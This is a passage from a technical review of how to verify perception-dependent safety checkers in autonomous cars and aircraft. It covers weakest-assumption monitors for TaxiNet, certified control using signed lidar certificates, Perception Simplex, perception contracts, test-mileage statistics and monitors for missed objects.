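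The researchers divided the distances and angles into bands and described the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states. They first confirmed that the system is safe if perception is perfect. Then they let the network output anything, found every sequence of outputs that could end in a violation, and traced each violation back to the last output that could have prevented it. Removing the bad sequences leaves what they call the weakest assumption, which a network satisfies if and only if it keeps the modelled aircraft safe.

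The coarsest version has three bands for distance and three for angle, which gives nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is at least 2.7 m to the right of the line and pointing more than about 12 degrees further right, only the three outputs that make the controller steer left are acceptable. One of them wrongly puts the aircraft in the central band, which does no harm because the controller gives the same command. If the aircraft is in the same place but pointing roughly straight ahead, six outputs are acceptable.

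Outputs can be safe much more often than they are correct. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images. If its errors in distance and angle are independent, as their model assumes, those rates imply that an aircraft on the right and pointing right would get the correct output about 31% of the time and a safe one about 74% of the time. Both rates are too low for an aircraft, but developers who saw only the first would not know which errors to work on.

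The assumption can also serve as a monitor while the aircraft is moving. The true position isn't available then, so the researchers derived a stricter version that refers only to the network's outputs. In effect, it starts from a known position, follows the commands that the outputs produce, and aborts when the next command could cause a violation. This version has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. With 101 distance bands, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and took 81.5 seconds to generate.

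In the researchers' simplified model, the monitored system never broke either safety rule. But the longer the aircraft taxied, the closer the probability of an abort came to 1, although this probability rose more slowly with a more accurate network. The monitor therefore guarantees safety by stopping the aircraft, and the guarantee also depends on the aircraft moving as the model describes.

A car in traffic is a harder case because its perception system outputs a list of objects whose length keeps changing, while TaxiNet outputs two numbers. The number of states grows quickly with each added object. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge this scaling problem and suggest merging outputs that lead to the same decision. Their published results cover a single aircraft with no other traffic.

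### Do researchers state these assumptions?

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which are computers that control physical machinery. It describes assumptions as the bridge between a proof about a model and a fact about a deployed system.

Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each by kind. Safety was the most common type of guarantee. Of the labels on assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling, such as how the researchers had simplified the system, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting performance guarantees. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it.

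The counts only partly support that conclusion. Li and colleagues say that their search probably favoured papers on modelling and verification, that some assumptions about sensing may have ended up under the broad label for simplifications, and that authors may omit assumptions for lack of space. But an unstated assumption is a problem whatever the reason, because nobody using the result can test it.

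They also left out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", because nothing could count as violating them. They want limits on sensor noise, lost readings and delay, minimum detection rates for the objects that matter most, and a short analysis of how the guarantee changes as those limits do. In the following-distance example, the limits could be that the car overstates the gap by at most 1 m, overstates the speed of the car ahead by at most 1 m/s, and loses sight of it for at most 0.3 seconds. The checker would then have to require a gap of 58.1 m, and engineers could test all three limits on the road.

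## Can the checker depend less on learned perception?

A limit on perception errors is useful only if someone can show that the perception software stays within it, which is hard for a neural network. A checker that shares the planner's world model depends completely on that network. Designers can try to reduce this dependence by giving the checker a cruder model built by simpler software, or by having the planning side supply evidence that the road is clear, so that the checker only has to test the evidence.

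### Guards that use no machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no machine learning to perceive the surroundings or choose a response. Engineers can then assure the guard by conventional means. If the guard uses machine learning for either task, the system is "unassuredly guarded", even if someone has proved the rest of the guard's code correct.

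One example of an assuredly guarded system is a drone that counts as safe as long as it stays inside a geofenced portion of airspace. Neural networks can fly the drone, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone gets too close to the boundary. Suppose the drone flies at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 m to stop. If its measured position may be wrong by 3 m, and it travels 1 m between the guard's checks every 0.1 seconds, the guard has to take over when the boundary appears to be less than 16.5 m away. The guard's local model contains only the drone's position and speed and the boundary, all of which an ordinary navigation system can supply.

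By contrast, the guard for a car in mixed traffic needs the positions of other road users, which usually come from a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that designers can sometimes change the task instead. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track doesn't need sophisticated perception.

Designers could also give the guard a second learned perception system with a simpler output, such as a list of unclassified objects with an oversized box around each. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to improve safety, but they say it is hard to assure. Some scenes are difficult for any perception system, so both systems may fail at once. The guard may also raise false alarms when the two models differ.

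### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Jackson and colleagues considered giving the guard its own simplified perception and decided that it wouldn't work. They want a monitor to be verifiable (small and simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (intervening only when the planned action is dangerous), and sensitive (preventing collisions in a wide range of typical conditions, not just making them less severe). They argue that a conventional monitor in a self-driving car can't be all three, because telling real dangers from harmless readings takes complex perception software.

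Suppose a simple monitor brakes when more than a set share of lidar readings come from closer than the car's stopping distance. If that share is small, falling snow will stop the car on an empty road. Raising it would prevent this, but the car may then hit a motorcycle, which fills only a small part of the view. Software that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle would solve this, but it would be harder to verify.

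Automatic emergency braking is already common in cars and works as a simple checker. Jackson and colleagues describe systems that brake when radar shows that the car ahead is too close. They consider these systems useful but not sensitive enough, because the car may brake too late to avoid a crash.

Making the system brake earlier reduces its tolerance. At 15 m/s, the BMW in the Munich tests needed 32.6 m to brake for a stationary obstacle but only 18.5 m to swerve around it. An emergency brake that acts at 32.6 m would interrupt a planner that was about to change lanes safely. If it acts only at 18.5 m, the car cannot stop in time and will hit the obstacle at almost 11 m/s unless it swerves.

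Bloomfield and Rushby add that forward collisions are only one kind of crash. They cite a US classification of crashes involving human drivers that has 37 categories, and tests in which emergency braking had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on sideways collisions at junctions. They also mention the counterargument that the cause hardly matters in the last second because the car can only brake or swerve. Even so, the guard would have to choose the right response every time.

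An emergency brake also restricts the planner. A planner that recognises a cardboard box might drive over it, but a guard that can't classify objects will brake hard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a second guard, which does use machine learning, between the planner and the emergency brake. It could change lanes early to avoid the box, so the car would rarely brake hard. They also suggest having several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic, and cameras with speed control on motorways. The software that chooses between the guards would then need assurance too.

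Jackson and colleagues argue from examples and don't prove impossibility. The geofence guard has all three properties because it doesn't have to interpret a scene. The conflict gets worse as a guard has to tell more kinds of objects apart, so it is most serious on an ordinary street.

### Evidence that the lane is empty

Jackson and colleagues propose an architecture called certified control, which leaves the difficult perception work to the main software but doesn't trust the result. It works like this:

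1. The lidar signs each reading with a code. In the simplest version, it calculates the code from the reading, the time and a secret number that only the lidar and the monitor have.
2. The main software removes the readings that it thinks are snow and proposes an action, such as driving on at the same speed. It then selects readings that show the lane is clear.
3. It sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, the selected readings and any information needed to interpret them.
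4. The monitor checks the certificate. If it passes, the car carries out the action. Otherwise the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

This works because a lidar reading is evidence of empty space as well as of an object. If a laser pulse comes back from something 40 m away, nothing blocked it before that point. Enough readings, close enough together, show that the whole space in between contains nothing larger than the gaps between them. The monitor applies three tests:

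- **Distance:** every reading comes from at least the stopping distance away.
- **Spread:** the readings extend across the full width of the lane and the full height that the car needs.
- **Density:** no gap between neighbouring readings is larger than a set limit.

*"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Richmond, 2020), a master's thesis from the same project, explains why the main software can't hide an obstacle. Suppose a mailbox 25 cm wide stands 10 m ahead and the car needs more than 10 m to stop. If the certificate contains any reading from the mailbox, it fails the distance test. If the software leaves those readings out, the certificate has a hole and fails the density test. If the software includes only readings from the empty part of the lane, the certificate fails the spread test. Invented readings have no valid signature. The software could also send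 old readings of an empty road, so the monitor has to compare the time in each signature with its own clock.

Unlike an object missing from a world model, readings missing from a certificate make the monitor more likely to reject the plan. A failure to recognise an obstacle therefore leads to a stop, whether or not one was needed, but not to a collision with an obstacle that the tests can detect.

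### Confetti and cables

The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale car with a lidar. To simulate snow, they dropped paper confetti in front of the car. The main software filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough room ahead. They then hung thin plastic cables in front of the car to represent fallen branches, and changed the software so that it wrongly removed them as snow. This left gaps in the certificate, and the monitor rejected it.

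The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main software. That ratio depends heavily on whether general-purpose libraries are counted, because they make up 2,064 of the main software's lines, and the part written to produce certificates has only 98. However, a real car's perception software would be far larger, while the monitor could stay about the same size.

The check is also fast. For one recorded scan, Richmond's software reduced more than 25,000 readings to about 70, and an earlier version of the monitor checked them in 0.6 milliseconds on a laptop. The lidar produces a new scan every 50 milliseconds. Signing and verifying 100 readings with the simplest method took another 1.4 milliseconds, but the researchers tested signatures only in simulation.

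Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the tests correctly, though the proof covers a slightly later version than the one that ran on the car. They also had to show that a certificate that passes the tests rules out an obstacle. Most of that argument relies on the fact that if neighbouring points on a line are never more than 10 cm apart, any stretch longer than 10 cm must contain at least one of them. They proved this fact by hand and also checked it with Z3, an automatic theorem prover, which found no counterexample for 3 to 99 points.

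Jackson and colleagues make a small mistake in going from a line to the two-dimensional view ahead. The lidar scans in horizontal rows, and the monitor allows each reading to be slightly above or below the height given for its row. To calculate the tallest obstacle that could go undetected, they add this allowance to the row spacing once. They should add it twice, because the readings in the upper row could all be too high while those in the lower row are too low. If the rows are 10 cm apart and the allowance is 1 cm, the gap can be 12 cm, not 11 cm. The mistake is easy to correct, but Z3 couldn't detect it because the researchers had used it to check only points on a line.

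### What a certificate can miss

The monitor can detect only obstacles that are both wide enough and tall enough. With one of Richmond's settings, the certificate rules out anything at least 3.5 cm wide at a distance of 3.7 m. At 96 m, the stopping distance from 70 mph, it rules out only obstacles at least 90 cm wide, which includes a car but not a motorcycle. Smaller horizontal gaps between readings would help but would require more readings. The vertical gaps are harder to reduce, because the lidar has only 16 rows and a car park barrier could fit between two of them.

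The monitor also can't tell a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, so it would stop the car for either. In very dense snow, too few readings would get through to fill the certificate. A bug in the main software could produce a bad certificate and stop the car on a clear road. Jackson and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but acknowledge that this is a problem when stopping is risky.

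The certificate also describes only the present. It can show that the lane is empty for the stopping distance, but not that a cyclist won't ride into it from the side. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules for cases like crossing traffic. The monitor would then need evidence about moving objects and their speeds, which is harder to supply than evidence of empty space.

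### A simple detector with known limits

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the checker its own, cruder perception. As in the Simplex architecture, a simple part can override a complex one. The complex part is Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which uses neural networks. The simple part is Depth Clustering, a lidar program that uses geometry and no machine learning. It only has to find how far away an obstacle is and which stretch of road it blocks, without classifying it.

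Depth Clustering starts from the bottom row of lidar readings and measures the slope between each reading and the one above it. On a flat road the slope is zero. If the slope changes by more than a set angle, such as 10 degrees, the higher reading must come from an obstacle.

Suppose a lidar is mounted 2 m above the road, and its lowest three beams would reach the road at 20, 25 and 33 m if the road were clear. A box 50 cm tall stands 22 m away. The lowest beam reaches the road in front of the box, and the next beam hits the box at a height of 24 cm. The slope between those two readings is about 7 degrees, so the program treats the box as road. If the box is 21 m away, the second beam hits it at 32 cm, the slope is about 18 degrees, and the program detects it. The program would also detect a box 70 cm tall at 22 m, because the third beam would hit it too, and the slope between two readings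 on a vertical surface is 90 degrees.

Bansal and colleagues worked out exactly when the step that separates road from obstacles detects an obstacle, and call the result a detectability model. They extended it to sloping surfaces, hills, measurement errors and objects with a gap underneath, such as cars. The model holds only if the laser pulses return normally, which they may not in fog or from very dark or shiny surfaces. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, and the lowest beam must reach the road in front of it. The model doesn't cover the later steps that group readings into objects and remove false alarms.

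If the car can detect every obstacle of a given height within a known distance, it can avoid stationary ones by driving slowly enough to stop within that distance. The highest safe speed is

```
v_max = sqrt((a*L)^2 + 2*a*D) - a*L
```

where `a` is the braking rate, `L` is the delay before braking starts and `D` is the distance available for stopping. In the researchers' simulation, the car brakes at 7.5 m/s² and must detect the back of a car, 75 cm tall. They calculate a limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 m.

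They assumed a delay of only 0.01 seconds. But in their measurements, the detector took up to 0.038 seconds, and the software that compares the results and decides whether to brake took up to 0.01 seconds more. With those delays, the limit falls to 17.4 m/s. If the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, it falls to 15.4 m/s.

The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. In 7,565 cases, an obstacle was at risk of a collision and far enough away for the roof lidar to see the road in front of it. The detector passed an automatic test in 7,402 of these cases. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none of the obstacles. In 153 of them the label was wrong, and in the other 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two objects. This result is encouraging, although many of the cases are the same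 obstacle in successive frames, and the scenes contained no fog or snow.

The evaluation also included 2,400 simulations in which the car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. In some of them, the vehicle was deleted from Apollo's list of objects. In those runs, the guard did as well as a car that braked immediately when the starting speed was below the limit, but had more collisions at higher speeds. The guard also caused some unnecessary braking in a test with no deleted objects.

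Perception Simplex partly avoids the conflict that Jackson and colleagues describe, because its guarantee is narrower. The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles of a minimum height, in suitable weather, below a speed limit. It does not cover a pedestrian walking into the road, although the guard may still brake for them.

### If the planning side were malicious

One way to test what a guard removes from the trusted base is to assume that an attacker who knows the whole design controls everything outside the guard. Any part the attacker could still use to cause harm remains in the trusted base, because a bug in that part could have the same effect.

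The malicious software couldn't fly the drone out of its geofence, but it could crash the drone into a crane inside the geofence. The guard removes the planner from the trusted base for staying inside the geofence, but not for avoiding collisions there. Similarly, if an emergency brake checks only for obstacles ahead, the planner could still steer sideways into a cyclist.

If the checker shares the planner's world model, learned perception stays in the trusted base, because a malicious perception system could delete a van from the world model.

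Perception can also return to the trusted base in a less obvious way. In Perception Simplex, the guard brakes only for obstacles that the main software hasn't reported. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The guard brakes at first, but releases the brakes once Apollo, the main software, detects the deer, even if the car then hits it. They designed it this way because the guard can't tell whether hitting the deer is safer than the alternatives. But malicious software could report every obstacle correctly and then drive into one, and the guard wouldn't brake.

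This matters for the crash in Tempe, which Bansal and colleagues include among the failures that motivated their design. Uber's software was already tracking the woman, so the guard wouldn't have braked if it had found her position in the main software's list. To remove the planner from the trusted base, the guard would have to check the planned trajectory against its own list of obstacles, whether or not the main software had reported them. This would also stop the car from driving over a cardboard box.

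In the published design of certified control, the certificate includes the stopping distance and the largest permitted gaps, but the signatures cover only the lidar readings. Malicious software could therefore put false values in the certificate, such as a stopping distance of 1 m or a permitted gap of 3 m. The monitor has to get these values from a trusted source instead. In Richmond's version, the stopping distance is written into the monitor's code.

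The position of the lane is harder to secure. The main software decides where the lane is, so it could place the lane on an empty strip beside the road and supply genuine readings from there while the car drives towards a van. Jackson and colleagues designed another certificate for this. The monitor checks that the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in a signed camera image. But the main software also supplies the brightness thresholds for that image and the calculation that maps the lines onto it, so the monitor would need to check those too. The researchers had tested this monitor but not formally verified it.

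## What evidence can show that the world model is accurate enough?

Certified control and Perception Simplex reduce what a checker must assume, but neither can establish where a cyclist will be in two seconds or how well the tyres will grip. A checker for ordinary streets therefore still needs a world model, and engineers need evidence that unsafe errors in it are rare enough. They can gather some of this evidence before the car goes into service by testing perception and calculating the consequences of its errors. The car can gather more as it drives by comparing the model with new sensor readings.

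### Counting the errors that matter

Developers usually score an object detector with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the detector assigned each class to objects of each true class. They compute two averages from this table, recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds) and precision (the share of its detections that are right).

These averages treat all objects alike. Suppose one detector misses 2% of vehicles, all of them parked more than 80 m away, and another misses 0.1%, all of them stopped in the car's own lane. The second detector has better recall, but its errors are the ones that could make a checker accept a plan to drive into a stopped vehicle.

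*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter based on papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021 and 2023), adapts the confusion matrix to the driving task. It uses a separate matrix for each range of distances and replaces object classes with statements that the planner acts on, such as "there is a pedestrian". If five people are waiting 20 m ahead, the car has to stop whether the detector finds all five or only three.

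The chapter applies these measures to PointPillars, an openly available lidar detector, using 6,019 lidar samples from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city drives. According to the chapter's counts, the detector found 66% of individual pedestrians between 11 and 20 m away. In samples with at least one pedestrian at that distance, it reported a pedestrian 78% of the time.

The higher figure can overstate the detector's performance, because finding a pedestrian on the left pavement doesn't make up for missing one in the lane. Badithela and colleagues therefore also divide each range into patches 2.5 m wide, roughly the width of a car, and score each patch separately, which lowers the detector's score. All these figures come from single scans, and a car that tracks objects over time would miss fewer of them.

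A more direct measure would be to run the trajectory checker twice on each recorded drive, once with the car's own world model and once with a careful reconstruction of what was really there. If the checker accepts a trajectory using the car's model but rejects it using the reconstruction, the car's model contained an unsafe error. This method counts errors in position, speed and class only when they affect the decision. The reconstruction also needs checking. When Bansal and colleagues inspected 163 apparent misses by their lidar detector, they found that 153 were labelling errors.

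### How much testing is enough?

Suppose unsafe errors happen at random, at an average rate of `p` per hour. The chance of seeing none in `T` hours is `exp(-p*T)`. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below `p`, engineers need a test long enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

```
exp(-p*T) = 0.05
T = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p
```

For a rate of 10^-7 per hour, or one error in ten million hours, this means 30 million hours without an error. One car driving day and night would need about 3,400 years, and a thousand cars about 3.4 years. If one error occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

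Thirty million hours at 50 km/h is 1.5 billion km. Jha and colleagues cite estimates, including one by the RAND Corporation, that range from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of test miles. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) also arrives at billions of miles, and adds that such a long test would not allow frequent software updates.

If the developer of the thousand cars releases new perception software every month, the cars complete about 730,000 hours on each version. If no errors occur in those hours, they support a claimed error rate of about 4 per million hours, which is about 40 times the target. Hours from earlier versions count only if the developer can show that the new version is no worse in any situation that matters. This is hard with a neural network, because retraining it can change its output in any situation.

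The calculation also assumes that the test resembles normal use. Antonante and colleagues point out that driving on empty streets provides less evidence than driving in dense traffic. Suppose that 1% of the 30 million hours were at night in the rain. Those 300,000 hours support only an error rate below 10^-5 per hour in such conditions. If customers spend 10% of their driving time at night in the rain, errors then could amount to 10^-6 per hour of all driving, ten times the target.

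Developers can avoid some test driving by running new perception software on old recordings, since the software's output doesn't affect what the sensors recorded. However, once they have used a recording to find and fix errors, it is no longer an independent test.

### From detection rates to the chance of a crash

A detection rate doesn't directly give the chance of a crash, because a car gets many opportunities to detect an obstacle as it approaches. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate bounds on this chance for an automatic emergency brake. In their example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when a neural network detects it. The car brakes lightly or hard depending on its speed and its distance from the obstacle, and it must stay more than 5 m away.

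A Markov decision process represents the car's approach as a finite set of states, each covering a small range of distances and speeds, and the probabilities of moving between them. A program called a model checker then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities that the car stays safe.

The researchers can work out the car's motion from physics, but they need test data for the detection probabilities. A single estimate could be too optimistic, so they calculate a range for each one:

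1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, such as 30 to 40 m.
2. For each bin, they count how often the network detected the obstacle and calculate a confidence interval for the average detection rate.
3. They widen the interval to allow for the difference in detection rate between the two ends of the bin. To estimate this difference, they fit a smooth curve to all the data.

One of their case studies uses an artificial detector that finds the obstacle 62% of the time at 30 m and 38% at 40 m. Suppose it finds the obstacle in 500 of 1,000 test images from the 30–40 m bin. If there are ten bins and the researchers want 95% confidence in the overall result, each bin's interval needs 99.5% confidence. The interval is then about 45.5% to 54.5%, which leaves out the true rates at both ends of the bin. The third step adds 24.5 percentage points on each side, so the model allows for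 any rate from 21% to 79%. Narrower bins need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, the true probability of staying safe lies within the calculated range. The proof assumes that the curve doesn't underestimate how much the detection rate changes within a bin. They report that this assumption largely held in their case studies, but leave the theory for future work.

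They also tested the method with YOLO11, a neural network for detecting objects, in the CARLA driving simulator. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 runs at 6 m/s towards a red Toyota Prius. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 m from the Prius at 20 m/s and used the emergency brake. It crashed in 330 of them.

The calculated range contained the measured probability of staying safe, about 34%, for every bin width tested, although the range became very wide with wide bins. When the calculation used raw detection rates instead of confidence intervals, the range never contained the measured probability. With confidence intervals but no widening, it did so only for narrow bins. The study shows that the method can give correct bounds for a brake that usually fails. Safety engineers need this because an overly optimistic calculation could lead them to approve such a brake.

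The evidence is limited to one obstacle in one simulator. The confidence intervals are calculated as if the 181,000 results were independent, but the results come from only 500 runs, so many are from nearly identical images.

The model also treats successive detections as independent, given the distance. Suppose a detector finds a van in 40% of images. If its misses are independent, the chance of missing the van ten times in a row is 0.6%. But if the misses have a lasting cause, such as white paint against a bright sky, the chance could be close to 60%. A safety calculation for a real car would have to account for such runs of misses.

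### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a limit on perception error and the conditions in which it applies. For example, a contract might state that, in dry weather and daylight, perception overstates the gap to a vehicle within 80 m by at most 1 m and its speed by at most 1 m/s. Engineers can include these limits in the checker's proof, and the checker then requires a larger gap. As long as the contract holds, the guarantee isn't probabilistic.

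Engineers still have to show that the perception system meets the contract. If they test 3,000 independent encounters with other vehicles and find no violation, the 3/p calculation supports a violation rate below 0.1% per encounter. A car with 20 such encounters an hour could still violate the contract once every 50 hours. Most violations might be harmless, but showing that they occur less than once in ten million hours would take 600 million encounters without a violation. The contract does specify what to test and under which conditions, and the car can monitor some of those conditions, such as rain and darkness, while driving.

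Engineers can sometimes derive the limits from geometry instead. Cleaveland and colleagues cite work that calculates error bounds for perception networks and work that models particular sensors in detail. Most of these models are of cameras used for following a road, and others are of cameras used for landing aircraft and the lidar on a racing car. The TaxiNet study described earlier also derived a kind of contract, which specifies the outputs that keep an aircraft safe on a taxiway.

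All these tasks have fairly simple scenes. For example, a line on a runway has a known shape, so researchers can calculate how it will look from any position. Cleaveland and colleagues consider such models difficult to extend to visually complex scenes. Nobody has a formula for all the ways a pedestrian with an umbrella could look in a camera image, for instance.

### Predicting the next sensor reading

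Tests before deployment can't cover everything a car will encounter, so the car also needs to detect when its model stops matching its surroundings. ModelPlex does this for motion by checking whether the car moved as the model's equations allow. Jha and colleagues propose a broader method, predictive processing.

Perception software usually starts from each new sensor reading and works out what could have caused it. In predictive processing, the car uses its world model to predict the next reading, then compares the prediction with the actual reading. If the difference is small, the car adjusts the model slightly. A large difference, which Jha and colleagues call a surprise, means that a sensor or its software has made an error, the model is wrong, or something unexpected has happened.

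Suppose the model predicts that the car ahead will be 40 m away, and the radar measures 40.4 m. If the prediction and the measurement are equally reliable, the software can use their average, 40.2 m. If the radar measures 30 m instead, averaging would make no sense, and the software has to find out what went wrong. Jha and colleagues compare their method to the Kalman filter, a standard way of tracking quantities such as position and speed, but they also want to predict the types and intentions of objects.

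If only one sensor's readings conflict with the model, the software can ignore that sensor briefly and rely on the others. If many sensors' readings conflict with it, the software should revise the model or, in extreme cases, rebuild it from scratch. The car can also act to get better readings, for example by moving into the shade of a lorry when the sun is dazzling its cameras.

A separate, slower part of the software uses general knowledge to interpret surprises. For example, a camera might detect a bicycle on a motorway when the bicycle is really a picture on the back of a van. The van was already in the model, and bicycles aren't normally allowed on motorways, so the software can keep the van in the model. It can also add a "ghost" vehicle behind a lorry that blocks the view, so that the planner allows for a hidden vehicle until the car can see behind the lorry.

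Ignoring a sensor delays the car's reaction if that sensor is right. If the lidar alone detects a pedestrian stepping out, and the software ignores the detection for three readings at ten a second, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers another 4.5 m before it reacts.

The method also can't detect an error that affects both the prediction and the reading. Jha and colleagues give the example of a system that can't detect red cars. Its sensors report no red cars, so its model predicts none, and every prediction appears correct until the vehicle hits a red car. They suggest looking for such faults before deployment, with a few million miles of simulated driving. This takes much less testing than demonstrating a very low failure rate, because a systematic fault shows up repeatedly. But a simulator can only reveal faults related to things its designers included.

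Jha and colleagues present predictive processing as a concept, without mathematics or a case study. Their argument depends on the claim that the model is safely approximate when its prediction errors are small, and they regard testing this claim as the most basic part of the safety argument.

### Cross-checking perception modules

A car can also compare the outputs of different perception modules. Antonante and colleagues use the example of a car that estimates its position from satellite signals, lidar, cameras and motion sensors. Tall buildings can disturb the satellite signals, and a crowded scene can mislead the cameras. If one module's position doesn't fit the movement another module measured, at least one of them is wrong.

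To identify faulty modules, Antonante and colleagues adapt a method for diagnosing faulty processors. Suppose five modules form a ring, and each tests the next. If only module 1 is faulty, module 5 reports the fault, while modules 2, 3 and 4 report no problems. The software ignores module 1's own report, because a faulty module can give any answer.

If modules 1 and 2 are both faulty, module 2 might report no problem with module 3. The results are then the same as when only module 1 is faulty, so the software can't identify all the faults. In general, identifying up to `t` faulty modules takes at least `2*t + 1` modules, and at least `t` others must test each one.

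This works best for quantities that a car can measure in several ways, such as its own position. It doesn't help if the cameras and lidar both miss a van, because their outputs still agree.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A proof about a vehicle usually depends on several assumptions, each of which may need its own monitor. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) shows how to combine the monitors' outputs into one estimate of whether the proof still applies.

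Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds. The researchers first calibrate the monitors, so that an assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where its monitor estimates 80%. If a proof needs two assumptions, the researchers can multiply the two probabilities. For example, 90% confidence that the vehicle started in a permitted state and 80% confidence that its sensor noise is within limits give 72% confidence in the proof.

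They also tried a weighted average, which can hide an assumption that probably fails. If one assumption almost certainly holds and the other has a 10% probability of holding, a simple average is about 55%, even though the proof probably doesn't apply. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities that two assumptions hold gives the probability that both hold only if the assumptions are independent. If heavy rain tends to violate both at once, the product is too low, which is a safe error. But assuming independence can be unsafe when the proof needs only one of two sensors to work. If each sensor works 90% of the time and they fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time. If they always fail together because of rain, at least one works only 90% of the time.

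Small errors in the monitors can also add up. If two monitors each report a probability that is off by at most 5 percentage points, and the product of the two reported probabilities is 90%, both must have reported at least 90%. Each assumption then holds with a probability of at least 85%, but Ruchkin and colleagues can guarantee only a probability of about 72% that both hold.

The tests used a simple simulated car that has to get up a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. As a predictor of the car's safety, the product had an average calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.29 and 0.24 for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, its error was 0.11, no better than that of the better monitor. In the worst range of confidence values, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points for both vehicles.

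A monitor like this can give a useful warning. For example, a vehicle could slow down when confidence falls below 70%. But the monitor's own errors are far too large for it to show that dangerous model errors occur less than once in ten million hours.

### A monitor for missed objects

*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes SPARQ, a neural network trained to classify a plan as safe, risky or safety-critical when the car has missed an object. Its inputs are the scene as the car perceives it, the plan, and the estimated position and speed of the missed object. If the plan is unsafe, the software searches the alternatives for a safer one.

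The researchers used Las Vegas traffic recordings from nuPlan, a dataset for testing driving software. For most of their examples, they removed a road user from a recorded scene and had a planner make plans without it. A program with traffic rules then scored each plan against the complete scene, and the researchers trained SPARQ to predict the resulting class.

| Measure | Average over the three classes | Safety-critical plans |
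|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 92% |
| Precision | 93% | 72% |

SPARQ's overall accuracy was also 90%. It missed 8% of the safety-critical plans, and 28% of its safety-critical warnings were wrong. It can assess about 256 plans in 24 milliseconds. For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues tested a more cautious method that rejects a plan if the missed object could reach any part of its path. One version missed 1% of the safety-critical plans, but 70% of its warnings were wrong.

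These results are good evidence that a network can quickly predict the rule-based scores for simulated failures in one city. They don't show how often SPARQ would prevent a crash, because a separate monitor would first have to detect that an object is missing, and the researchers gave SPARQ this information. If the monitor detected only half of the missed objects, the two together would catch about 46% of the dangerous plans.

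Even if the other monitor were perfect, 92% recall would be far too low. If missed objects led to a dangerous plan once every 1,000 hours, SPARQ would fail to detect one every 12,500 hours, a rate 800 times the target of one in ten million hours.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary driving, where dangerous plans are rare. Chakraborty and colleagues report an overall false-alarm rate of 8.1%. If that rate held in ordinary driving and one plan in a thousand were dangerous, only about one warning in 90 would be correct. The researchers leave robustness to other places and driving styles for future work.

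Once the car has located the missing object, it could also add the object to the local model and run the verified checker again. That would keep SPARQ out of the trusted base. The trusted base would still include the monitor that discovers missing objects, and discovering them is the harder problem.

### Hazards the model can't represent

Calibration makes a model's probabilities match how often things happen, but only for the possibilities the model includes. Suppose a model can represent only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and a cable is hanging across the road. The model's probabilities may all be perfectly calibrated, including a 99.9% probability that the road ahead is clear of all three. But none of them covers the cable, so the checker may accept a plan to drive into it.

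In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this argument about world models in general. They distinguish randomness in the world from a lack of knowledge about it, and point out that the relevant possibility may be missing from the model. If it is, neither better calibration nor software that later assigns a risk to each predicted outcome can recover it.

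They also argue that training a model to predict the most likely future can make this problem worse. When a car turns left across traffic, the way is usually clear, so a model can predict well on average without representing a pedestrian who might come out from behind a parked van. Ma and colleagues want models to keep unlikely possibilities that would change the car's decision. Developers can test whether a possibility matters by removing it from the model and seeing if the decision changes. This test works only for possibilities that someone has already thought of.

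They propose that the model report its limits to the safety checker, so the car can wait, move forward slowly to see more, or abandon the manoeuvre when it has too little evidence. Their paper contains no experiments, and its list of open problems includes the question of when there is enough evidence to act.

Adding a general category for unknown objects can help. The lidar methods of Jackson and colleagues and of Bansal and colleagues in effect do this, within their limits on size and distance.

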